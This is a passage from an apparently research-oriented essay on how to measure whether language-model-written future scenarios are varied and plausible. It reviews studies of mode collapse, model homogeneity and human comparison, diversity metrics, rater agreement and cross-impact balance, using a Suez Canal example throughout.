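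*Lost in the Request* (2026) used a similar method to vary its rewritten e-mail requests. A model that rewrote one request at a time kept using the same stock opening. The paper therefore asked for six versions per call and varied them by assigning each a different framing from a menu that people had written.

An examiner can give less help by asking the model to name the drivers in a separate call and then using whatever it names. Comparing the resulting scenarios with ones drawn using the examiner's own drivers shows how much the examiner contributed.

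### Where mode collapse comes from

A base model is a language model that has not been post-trained. The stages of post-training are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers; preference optimisation, which trains it on raters' choices between two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that pass a check or score well.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to the raters' taste. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, which the researchers call typicality bias. To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

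*Verbalized Sampling* turns this into a formula. Suppose that a rater's score is the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. If developers then train for high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, the best result for the training procedure is

P_new(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

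When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which widens the gaps in probability between equally good answers. If α equals β, γ is 2. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as halving the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers rather than on each token. In the canal example, halving the temperature raised the probability of "collision" from 0.60 to 0.78. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

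The estimate may partly measure clarity and fluency, since text with a high probability often has both, and a rater has good reason to call a clear answer helpful. Matching the answers on correctness does not remove differences in clarity or fluency. Still, any reward for familiarity works against what planners want, because a scenario should depart from what its readers expect.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the training objective, maximising expected reward, is enough to cause collapse by itself, even where several answers are valid. If so, using raters with perfectly neutral taste would not solve the problem.

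### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training may also expose a preference the model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue for this view with three experiments. The first used OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models whose developers publish a version after each training stage. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions taken from the Artificial Hivemind study of similarity across models. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning raised this similarity only a little.

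They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics, which included time and doubt, yet the model favoured one image for four of the five. In further runs, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of outputs. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was between 1 and 12 per cent. The model did not adopt images from food, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

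In the third experiment, Fortier and colleagues used only base models and changed the prompt. When Llama 3.1 8B completed a bare sentence about time, its images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the text before the sentence began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, 87 per cent of its metaphors compared time to a river. OLMo 3 7B compared time to a thief in 85 per cent of cases, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76 per cent. The metaphors varied more on other topics. Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, appeared in only 16 per cent of cases.

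These results show that a base model can collapse without any post-training, but post-training may still do more than reveal what is already there. The model learned an implausible time metaphor from just five to seven copies, and commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger than the one in this study. Fortier and colleagues also did not examine the original training data, and they tested only short metaphors on five topics. A scenario can diverge at many more points than a short metaphor can.

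Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue that post-training data reduces the variety of a model's answers. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks and compared their variety with that of the base model. The Think line, trained on reasoning texts written by two other models, lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety at supervised fine-tuning and ended with 38 per cent of it. The Instruct line, trained on more varied sources, lost 38 per cent at fine-tuning and another 23 at preference optimisation, and ended with 34 per cent.

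The developers had started the Instruct line from the fine-tuned Think model, so the broader data must have restored some variety. Karouzos and colleagues put the median recovery at 40 per cent of what the Think model had lost. This seems inconsistent with the idea that fine-tuning can only expose a fixed preference. A third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93 per cent of the variety, which suggests that reinforcement learning need not reduce variety much. But the rewards used to train this line did not cover creative writing, and its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's.

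The finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97 per cent of those comparisons. Their stories were better but much more alike. A score that estimates how many truly different texts a set contains was about 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and about 2.6 for 16 from either finished model. The Think model's wording became more varied, though, as in the two accounts of a grounded ship that share a plot but few words.

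The two studies are largely compatible. Base models have favourite answers, but they also produce many others, and post-training can make the favourites the default. How strongly it does so depends on the training data. Raters' taste may contribute even before preference optimisation, because developers often fine-tune on sample answers from models that have already been post-trained.

An examiner most needs to know whether the model can still give the rarer answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot by themselves restore the lost variety. When they switched off the Think models' reasoning, accuracy fell and variety did not return. Changing the request does more. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the variety of answers to a direct prompt fell from 22.5 per cent in the base model of Tülu 3 70B to 5.3 per cent after preference optimisation. Asking for probabilities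 raised it to about 15 per cent, so the model could still give many of the rarer answers.

### The Suez question asked in three ways

Suppose an examiner asks a model ten times for one scenario about shipping through the Suez Canal over the next two years. Eight replies describe attacks in the Red Sea and two describe a grounded ship. A judge who scores each reply separately may give all ten high marks and miss that there are only two stories. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that no measure of single outputs can detect mode collapse, because each output is good. A judge who compares all ten may wrongly conclude that the model cannot come up with other scenarios, such as a rise in tolls.

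The examiner next asks for five scenarios with probabilities. The model lists attacks (0.40), a grounding (0.25), higher tolls (0.15), a pilots' strike (0.12) and an oil spill (0.08). Under every heading, ships go round the Cape, freight rates rise and traffic recovers within months. Only the causes differ, so a judge who counts headings would overstate the variety. The probabilities also add up to 1, which wrongly suggests that nothing else could happen.

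Finally, the examiner names two drivers, whether armed groups attack ships and whether Egypt raises its tolls, and asks for one scenario for each combination. The four scenarios have different causes because the examiner specified them, but a judge may credit the model for that variety. None of the scenarios includes a ship running aground, because neither driver covers that, and a judge may blame the model for the omission.

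The combination of attacks and higher tolls is the most informative. Attacks would leave the canal half empty, which gives Egypt a reason to lower its tolls and win carriers back, but its shortage of foreign currency gives it a reason to raise them. A model adds very little to the drivers if it only puts the attack story and the toll story side by side without explaining why Egypt raises tolls anyway.

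### What to record

A reader can judge such results only if the examiner publishes the full prompt, including any standing instructions and earlier turns, the model's exact version, the date and the sampling settings. Many systems use a cutoff called top-p, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. In the earlier example, with collision at 0.60, strike at 0.30 and bombing at 0.10, a cutoff of 0.9 would remove "bombing", so it would never appear in any number of runs. Fortier and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.0, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.95 and 0.6, so their similarity figures are not directly comparable.

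Besides fixing the number of runs in advance, the examiner should report every model tried. Liu and colleagues scored sets of 50 answers to everyday open-ended questions against an ideal set of 50 distinct, top-quality answers. The best single model scored 23.8 per cent, while choosing the best model for each question after seeing the scores gave 33.0 per cent. An examiner who reports only the best set for each question would therefore credit language models with a result that no single model achieved.

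The record should also include discarded outputs, each with the reason it was removed. In *Lost in the Request*, a program removed versions that failed its checks, then kept the one whose opening words it had used least so far. It discarded at least five of every six versions. This works for someone who needs varied e-mails, but a test of variety that did the same would partly measure the filter. An examiner who deletes duplicates, refusals and contradictory drafts without recording them creates the same problem, because readers cannot tell whether ten good scenarios came from ten drafts or from two hundred.

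## How to measure whether the scenarios differ

To measure how varied a full set of drafts is, an examiner has to choose which texts to compare and what counts as a difference between them. In the Suez test, for example, ten separate replies contained only two stories, and one reply with five headings contained five causes but only one course of events.

### Within one answer, across runs and across models

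The scenarios can come from one answer, several runs of one model, or several models. In each invented case below, two models answer the same question ten times.

| Case | Stories in one answer | Stories in one model's ten runs | Stories in both models' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer lists the same five scenarios | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One model always writes about attacks, the other always about tolls | 1 | 1 | 2 |
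| Each answer contains one scenario, and each model covers the same five over its ten runs | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Variety can be measured within a single answer, across repeated runs of a prompt, or across models. Most studies measure it across runs or models. A planner who sends one prompt gets a varied set only if the scenarios in that answer differ from each other. Repeating the prompt or using a second model adds variety only if the new answers differ from the first. The critics' claim is about sets of scenarios, which a model can also write in a single answer.

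### Average similarity

The most common measure is the average embedding similarity over all pairs of texts. A set of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 texts give 1,225.

This takes little effort, and nobody has to decide what counts as an idea. But very different sets can have the same average. Suppose that two texts with the same story score 0.9 and two texts with different stories score 0.7. If seven of ten scenarios are about attacks and the other three each have a different story, 21 pairs share a story and 24 do not, so the average is 0.79. Ten loose paraphrases of one story could also average 0.79, but they would give the planner one story instead of four.

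In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well embedding similarity matches human judgment. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, with three ratings per pair. The rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, was 0.417 for embedding similarity, 0.538 for a simple count of shared word sequences, and 0.606 for a method that uses the same embedding model but matches the two texts sentence by sentence. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave its similarity of meaning only 3 out of 5.

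Ninety pairs is a small sample, and none of this was tested on scenarios. Still, matching by sentence seems sensible for them, because each sentence in a short scenario usually describes one step.

### Counting ideas

The examiner can instead sort the texts into groups that share an idea and count the groups. A plain count gives a story that appears once in a hundred texts the same weight as one that appears 97 times. The effective number of ideas corrects for this. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

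effective number = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of texts with idea i. Four ideas with equal shares give exp(ln 4) = 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94, and the effective number is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. The set is about as varied as one with two or three equally common ideas. The ten Suez replies, eight about attacks and two about a grounded ship, have an effective number of 1.65.

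The result depends on how finely the examiner sorts the answers. If the story with a share of 0.7 is about attacks, the examiner could split it into missile attacks (0.4) and drone attacks (0.3). The effective number then rises from 2.6 to 4.1, although the texts are the same. The examiner should therefore write down a sorting rule before reading the answers.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has read one would benefit from reading the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. Its labels matched theirs on 79 of the remaining 100 pairs, although an appendix gives 71. The model did better than embedding-based and word-overlap measures, but 21 to 29 errors per 100 pairs is still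 a lot for a small set of scenarios.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) adds that what counts as a meaningful difference depends on the task. Scenarios should count as different if they differ in what happens or why, so a new cause counts but a new name for a ship does not.

The examiner should also compare sets of equal size, because a set of ten texts cannot have an effective number above ten, and rare ideas turn up only in large samples.

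### Similarity on real queries

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and each other. They started with 37,426 English queries that people had sent to GPT-4, and used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that were open-ended, meaning they had more than one good answer. GPT-4o also sorted these into categories, which could overlap. Users wanted creative content in 58.0 per cent of the queries and hypothetical scenarios in 22.2 per cent.

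The researchers then chose 100 of these queries and had each model answer every query 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. For each model and query, they averaged the similarity of all pairs of answers. In 79 per cent of cases, the average was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

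They also tried min-p, a sampling rule that sets the cutoff for improbable tokens based on the model's confidence. Even at a temperature of 2.0, 81 per cent of pairs scored above 0.7, and 61.2 per cent scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same query was between 71 and 82 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two groups on a two-dimensional plot, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

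Jiang and colleagues call this an Artificial Hivemind and fear that it could make people's thinking more uniform in the long run. They conclude that developers need to address it in training.

### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison with random pairs of answers. A random pair might combine an advertisement for an invented religion with an explanation of what extra oxygen would do, which have almost nothing in common. Any two sensible answers to the same query will score as more similar than that, whether models or people write them. The researchers therefore measured how similar two answers to the same query are when they express different ideas.

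For this, they used answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They grouped the answers by idea in two ways. For 50 queries, a program grouped them by their embeddings. For 15 queries, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per query and assigned each to one idea. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second.

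| Pairs of answers to the same query | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs in the original min-p test | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 therefore does not show that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs scored above 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, so an effect remains under the stricter baseline. That baseline may be somewhat too high, because models could share a style that makes different ideas look alike.

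Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well the score detects shared ideas. Given one pair of answers with the same idea and another with different ideas, it ranks the first pair higher about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Another of the original tests measured how similar different models' answers are. For each query, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models. Those 50 would come from one model if no two models overlapped, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 writers who think differently.

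### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

The re-analysis also tested the claim that the metaphors fall into two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 mostly newer models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4, a pickpocket in 16.4 and a weaver in 13.6. In the answers from the 43 original models, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3. Both sets have one dominant image and many rare ones, rather than two groups.

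The percentages for the 15 models add up to more than 100 because 132 answers, all from five of the models, gave several metaphors. The effective number of images was 6.23 with these answers included, but 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent of which included a river. Most of the variety in the pool thus came from long answers by a few models, and someone who looked only at the pooled figure might credit all 15 models with it.

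An effective number of 1.86 could also describe just two images with shares of about 69 and 31 per cent. The examiner should therefore report the share of the most common idea as well.

Variety depended heavily on the topic. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics in advance, and Claude Fable 5 assigned one idea to each of 100 answers per topic. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.57 for metaphors about change to 4.90 for metaphors about nature. Time had the second-lowest figure, 1.63, so the original example was unusually repetitive.

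The researchers also dispute that the remedy has to come from training. In their view, nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor prompt, and each raised variety on most of their embedding measures. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling images raised one measure, of how many directions the embeddings spread in, from 13.8 to 44.8.

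An embedding measure can triple while the number of ideas barely changes. For the same prompt, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20 per cent to around 40, which makes both figures less certain.

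Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the answers concentrate on one image. Their own models were also about as repetitive as the original ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. They claim only that the published evidence fails to establish a hivemind, not that models are diverse. They leave open whether the new prompts made the metaphors worse and whether people's answers would have been more varied.

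### Why the comparison needs people

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If most people asked for a metaphor for time would choose a river, models that do so are reproducing human habits accurately. If only a tenth would, the models' answers are less varied than the text they learned from. The figure of 80.5 per cent fits either possibility, so a study needs answers from people to the same prompt.

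The right group of people to compare a model with depends on the question. One person asked ten times for the best car will probably name the same car each time, while ten people will name several. Ten runs of a model may look repetitive next to the ten people and varied next to the one person. If many users will rely on the same model, the right comparison is a crowd. A planner who wants the model to replace a workshop should compare it with the workshop's members, and one who wants it to replace an expert should compare it with a list of scenarios from that expert.

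It has also become hard to find answers that people wrote themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

### People and models on the same task

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. For the main comparison, they used seven models, each from a different developer. Participants listed creative uses for an object such as a fork, wrote a chain of words in which each word was suggested by the one before, and named ten words that were as unrelated as possible. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, measured as 1 minus their embedding similarity.

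| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chain of words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

When each answer was scored separately, the models' uses for an object were about as original as the people's (0.711 and 0.696). These scores alone would not have shown that the models had so many answers in common.

Part of the gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the distances were 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models, a gap about half the original size. They also told the models to be bold and promised $200 for the best score, which raised the models' distance on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so a small gain after a request for creativity may not come from creativity.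 All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

*NoveltyBench* counted distinct answers. Over ten runs, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 20 models, gave the most, with 6.74. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on a combined measure of novelty and quality, which means many of its extra answers were poor.

For 100 of the prompts, the study compared one answer from each of eight of the researchers with eight answers from each of three models. When the models were given the same prompt repeatedly, their answers varied less than the people's. Asked to name one winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, the eight people gave seven different names, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five published replies. Paraphrasing the prompt or asking for novel answers increased the models' variety only slightly. But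 when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, all three produced roughly as much variety as the people.

This last comparison favours the models, because the people could not see one another's answers. But eight colleagues at one institution are probably less varied than the general public. The result still matters for scenarios, because a model writing a list of scenarios can also see its earlier ones.

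### Single words

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for one word and counts exact matches, so it needs neither embeddings nor judges. Parikh first released the census in July 2026 and enlarged it that October to 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight runs each. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95 per cent of the time. Asked to pick any word, they said "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the responses. The one-word limit did not cause this, since "oak" was just as common when Parikh removed the limit.

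As a human baseline, Parikh used the first word on each of the lists that American students had written around 2004. Across the 20 categories that could be compared, the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Parikh then gave each model a single vote, as each student had, so that repetition within a model could not affect the result. For the 14 categories with enough data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

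The students were a narrow group, and they wrote lists while the models named one thing. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious favourite. When asked for a country, 66 per cent of the students named the United States, which made them much less varied than the models in that category. Even so, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories, and the gap is too large for embeddings to explain.

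In an earlier version of the census, 44 models gave 4 different answers when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual fruit. But 44 per cent of the answers to the second request were "durian", and three fruits made up 84 per cent. A planner who asks several models for a surprising scenario may likewise get the same one from most of them.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

If models are converging, using several of them will add less and less variety. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared models released over three years, using the queries from Jiang and colleagues and the test that asks for uses for an object. Variety, as measured by embeddings, fell over that period.

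Qiu and colleagues found more mixed results in 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between different models fell by 10.0 per cent, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. But when Qiu's team matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 9.6 per cent. Newer models may therefore give answers with the same general topic but somewhat different details. Answers from the same model became more alike on most of the study's 25 measures, including measures of style and layout.

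To compare models with each other and with themselves, Qiu and colleagues used the score

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where D is the average distance between random pairs, between answers from different models, or between answers from the same model. N is 1 if switching to another model adds no more variety than running the same one again. For 18 current models, the embedding distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.905. This makes switching look almost useless. But the distance between models is 74 per cent larger than the distance within one, and N is close to 1 mainly because random pairs are so far apart. It is the same weak baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised.

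### From metaphors to scenarios

None of these comparisons between people and models used the kind of question that planners ask. The hypothetical queries in Jiang and colleagues come closest, but the paper's figure of 79 per cent covers all kinds of query together. One hypothetical query is about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Models that agree on the answer may simply be right, because chemistry and biology determine much of it, whereas nothing comparable determines what will happen to the Suez Canal.

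Most short metaphors involve one choice, while a scenario involves several, such as what starts the trouble, who responds and how it ends. If these choices were independent, we could multiply their effective numbers to get the effective number of scenarios. Three choices with an effective number of 1.86 each, the figure for time metaphors, would give about 6.4. In practice the choices depend on each other, which lowers the total. In the Suez reply with five probabilities, every cause led to the same detour round the Cape and the same recovery.

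The examiner can therefore count causes and consequences separately. That reply has an effective number of 5 for causes, if each counts once, and 1 for consequences. Either count alone would misrepresent how varied the set is, because the scenarios begin in five different ways but lead to the same consequence.

Facts also constrain scenarios more than they constrain metaphors. Only some events can close a canal, whereas almost any object can be a metaphor for time, so some repetition across runs is reasonable. Planners still need the less common possibilities, because they want the set to include each important possibility once, however often people write about it.

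There is less evidence on longer texts. Dhingra cites a study in which each additional essay from a model added less variety than the one before, and the decline was faster than for essays by people. This suggests that length alone doesn't prevent repetition. However, long texts on one question share more of their vocabulary, which can raise their embedding similarity even when the plots differ.

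The results for repeated prompts probably apply best when a planner asks for one scenario at a time. They apply less well when a model writes five scenarios in one answer, because the models in *NoveltyBench* came close to the variety of eight people when given their own earlier answers. To test this for scenarios, an examiner could give the same canal question to fifty people and to fifty runs of a model, asking each for one scenario and then for four more. Readers who did not know which texts came from the model would sort them by cause and by consequence. Comparing the first scenarios would measure variety across people and across runs, and comparing the five scenarios in each set would measure variety within an answer.

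## How to judge whether the scenarios are plausible

A set of scenarios can score high on every measure of variety because it includes impossible stories. For example, a story in which the Suez Canal closes because it has frozen over adds a new cause and a new plot. Someone therefore has to judge whether each scenario could happen given what is known. This is harder than counting ideas because most of the evidence lies outside the text.

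### Why fluent prose is weak evidence

Suppose a scenario about a strike at the Suez Canal contains this sentence: "When the pilots walked out, the authority kept the northern lock open for tankers and turned the container ships away." This could not happen, because the Suez Canal runs at sea level and has no locks, but the sentence reads well and its events follow in a sensible order. A language model could easily give it a high probability because it resembles many sentences people have written about the Panama Canal, which does have locks.

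When a person writes a detailed, orderly account of a shipping crisis, readers can infer that the writer has probably studied the subject, because few people could write one otherwise. The inference is much weaker for a model, which can write smoothly about a canal even when it has confused that canal with another.

Some rating forms make this problem worse. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) used a checklist to assess model-written descriptions of how people would use a program. The checklist covered plausibility along with readability, structure and level of detail, so a text that does well on the last three can get a good total even if a specialist would reject what it describes.

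### A procedure for judging

The examiner gives human planners and the model the same question, background material and word limit. An editor puts all the scenarios into one format and removes signs of authorship, such as bold headings or a closing offer to write more, without correcting the content. Raters get the scenarios in random order without being told who wrote them. After scoring them, they guess whether a person or the model wrote each one. If they guess right far more often than chance would predict, the blinding has failed, and their scores may partly reflect what they think of AI.

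The form should ask separate questions:

- Could these events happen, given what is known today?
- How likely are they within the next two years?
- How clearly is the scenario written?
- Which step, if any, could not follow from what came before, and why?

Raters may mark a scenario down for being improbable unless they are asked about likelihood separately. Almost any detailed story is improbable. If a scenario has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, even though nothing in it is far-fetched. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, also distinguishes plausibility from likelihood, saying that foresight in government policy should explore unexpected futures as well as those that seem probable. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*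 (2024) lists plausibility separately from coherence, granularity and relevance for model-written statements about the effects of new technology.

One expert is not enough, because a canal scenario covers several fields. An insurer will notice if cover returns too quickly after an attack, and a canal pilot will notice the lock. People also apply different standards, as *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce* (2025) shows on a different task. Three annotators each judged 2,925 model-written situations where someone might use a product. All three found 82.9 per cent of them plausible, but the strictest annotator rejected 21.5 per cent and the most lenient only 2.38 per cent.

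The figure of 82.9 per cent looks like strong agreement, but it is close to what chance would produce. On average the annotators rejected 6.78 per cent. If each had rejected that share at random without reading anything, all three would still have accepted 0.9322³, or 81.0 per cent. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (P_observed − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The study's vote counts imply that two annotators gave the same verdict 88.8 per cent of the time, while chance would give 87.4 per cent, so kappa is only about 0.11. The annotators agreed better on the worst cases. At least two of them rejected 3.0 per cent of the situations, and chance would give 1.3 per cent.

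Kappa tends to be low when nearly every scenario passes, because raters then have few chances to agree on a rejection. The examiner can prevent this by planting faults in some scenarios, which also tests whether the raters notice faults at all.

Raters may disagree because one of them knows more about the subject, not because they were careless. If four experts accept the strike scenario and the canal pilot rejects it, the pilot is right, and an average score would hide the mistake. The examiner should publish each rater's independent scores and reasons before letting the raters discuss them.

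### What people have rated so far

Early assessments were mostly informal. *AI assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (2023) concludes that chatbots can supply base material for scenarios but are unlikely to replace the people who write them. It also concludes that the results depend heavily on how well the user prompts the chatbot.

In *The Time Machine*, Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) tested a scenario generator built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in six workshops with 222 participants. Most were professionals in fields such as health care, and few had experience of scenario planning. Each group proposed a hypothesis about the future and chose up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards, and the program turned these into a scenario. For each of the 198 scenarios produced, participants answered two yes-or-no questions: whether it had generated debate and whether it had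 contributed new ideas.

| Workshop topic | Scenarios | Generated debate | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education services | 32 | 47% | 52% |
| Governance of resources | 42 | 94% | 71% |
| Inequality | 26 | 73% | 50% |
| Challenges for health care | 35 | 84% | 79% |
| Digital health services for the elderly | 52 | 77% | 69% |
| Reversing poor health forecasts | 11 | 82% | 100% |

Neither question is about plausibility, and even an absurd scenario can start a debate. The answers come closer to measuring whether a scenario challenged the group. They also don't show how much GPT-4 contributed, because the participants had supplied the hypothesis and the drivers. The figures rose after the first workshop, but the researchers changed the prompt and the type of hypothesis along the way, and each workshop had different participants. Participants did complain that the scenarios were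 too optimistic about technology, a criticism of plausibility that would not have shown up in the answers to either question.

*AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) used more formal scores. Two authors checked 34 model-written responses and accepted the 30 that depicted the impacts the prompt asked for. A climate expert and two small language models then scored these 30 for faithfulness to the source material, relevance to the prompt and focus in their use of the sources. A scenario could score well on all three measures and still describe something that could not happen. The study also cannot show whether experts agree, because only one human expert scored the responses.

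*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) measured plausibility directly by having workers rate scenarios about their own jobs. The scenarios describe risks that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could create at work. Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios. On a scale up to 5, the average ratings were 4.03 for plausibility, 3.70 for usefulness and 2.96 for originality.

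Because these workers knew the jobs, their ratings are the best evidence from the three studies that people find model-written scenarios plausible. But a score of 4.03 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Scenarios by experienced planners might score 4.5 on the same form, or they might score 3.5 because planners' scenarios are supposed to depart from what readers expect. The workers also gave the model's scenarios a low score for originality, so the scenarios may have seemed plausible because they were familiar.

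How people use the model also affects how plausible they find its scenarios. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, found three ways of using ChatGPT for corporate foresight. Some users delegated the whole task, some worked back and forth between the model's ideas and their own, and others used it to expand on what they already believed. Users in the last group will probably find the scenarios plausible whatever their quality, so the people who wrote the prompts should not rate the scenarios.

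The literature seems to contain no blinded comparison in which experts rated scenarios by a model and by human planners on the same open question. It is therefore untested whether models write scenarios as plausible as those planners write.

### Checking whether the drivers fit together

Raters can overlook a conflict between two parts of a scenario, especially if the prose is good. Cross-impact balance checks whether the states of several drivers support one another, regardless of the prose. It is a form of cross-impact analysis, a family of techniques that Gordon and Hayward introduced in 1968, according to *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009). These techniques start from experts' judgments because much of what people know about political and economic systems exists only as qualitative insight.

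The experts choose the drivers and a few possible states for each. They then score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, here from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A combination z contains one state for each driver. The support that it gives to state l of driver j is

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i → j; zᵢ, l), summed over all drivers i other than j,

where C is the experts' score for the influence of driver i, in its current state zᵢ, on that state of driver j. A combination is consistent if every driver is in the state with the most support. Ties are allowed.

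Scenarios for the Suez Canal could vary three drivers: whether attacks on ships in the Red Sea continue or stop, whether Egypt raises or cuts its tolls, and whether container lines use the canal or go round the Cape. The scores below are invented.

| Influence of | on tolls: raised | on tolls: cut | on route: Cape | on route: canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks continue | −1 | +1 | +3 | −3 |
| Attacks stop | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
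| Tolls raised | | | +1 | −1 |
| Tolls cut | | | −1 | +1 |
| Lines use the Cape | −2 | +2 | | |
| Lines use the canal | +2 | −2 | | |

For simplicity, the example assumes that neither tolls nor routes affect the attacks. Both states of the attack driver therefore have a support of 0, so either one passes.

In one combination, the attacks continue, Egypt cuts its tolls and the lines use the Cape. Cutting tolls has a support of 1 + 2 = 3, and raising them has −1 − 2 = −3. Using the Cape has 3 − 1 = 2, and using the canal has −3 + 1 = −2. Both the tolls and the route are in the state with more support, so the combination is consistent. The attacks keep the lines away even though the canal has become cheaper.

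If Egypt raises its tolls while the attacks continue and the lines use the Cape, the route passes, because the Cape now has a support of 3 + 1 = 4. But raising tolls still has a support of −3 and cutting them has 3, so the tolls fail and the combination is inconsistent. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one is that the attacks stop, the lines use the canal and Egypt raises its tolls.

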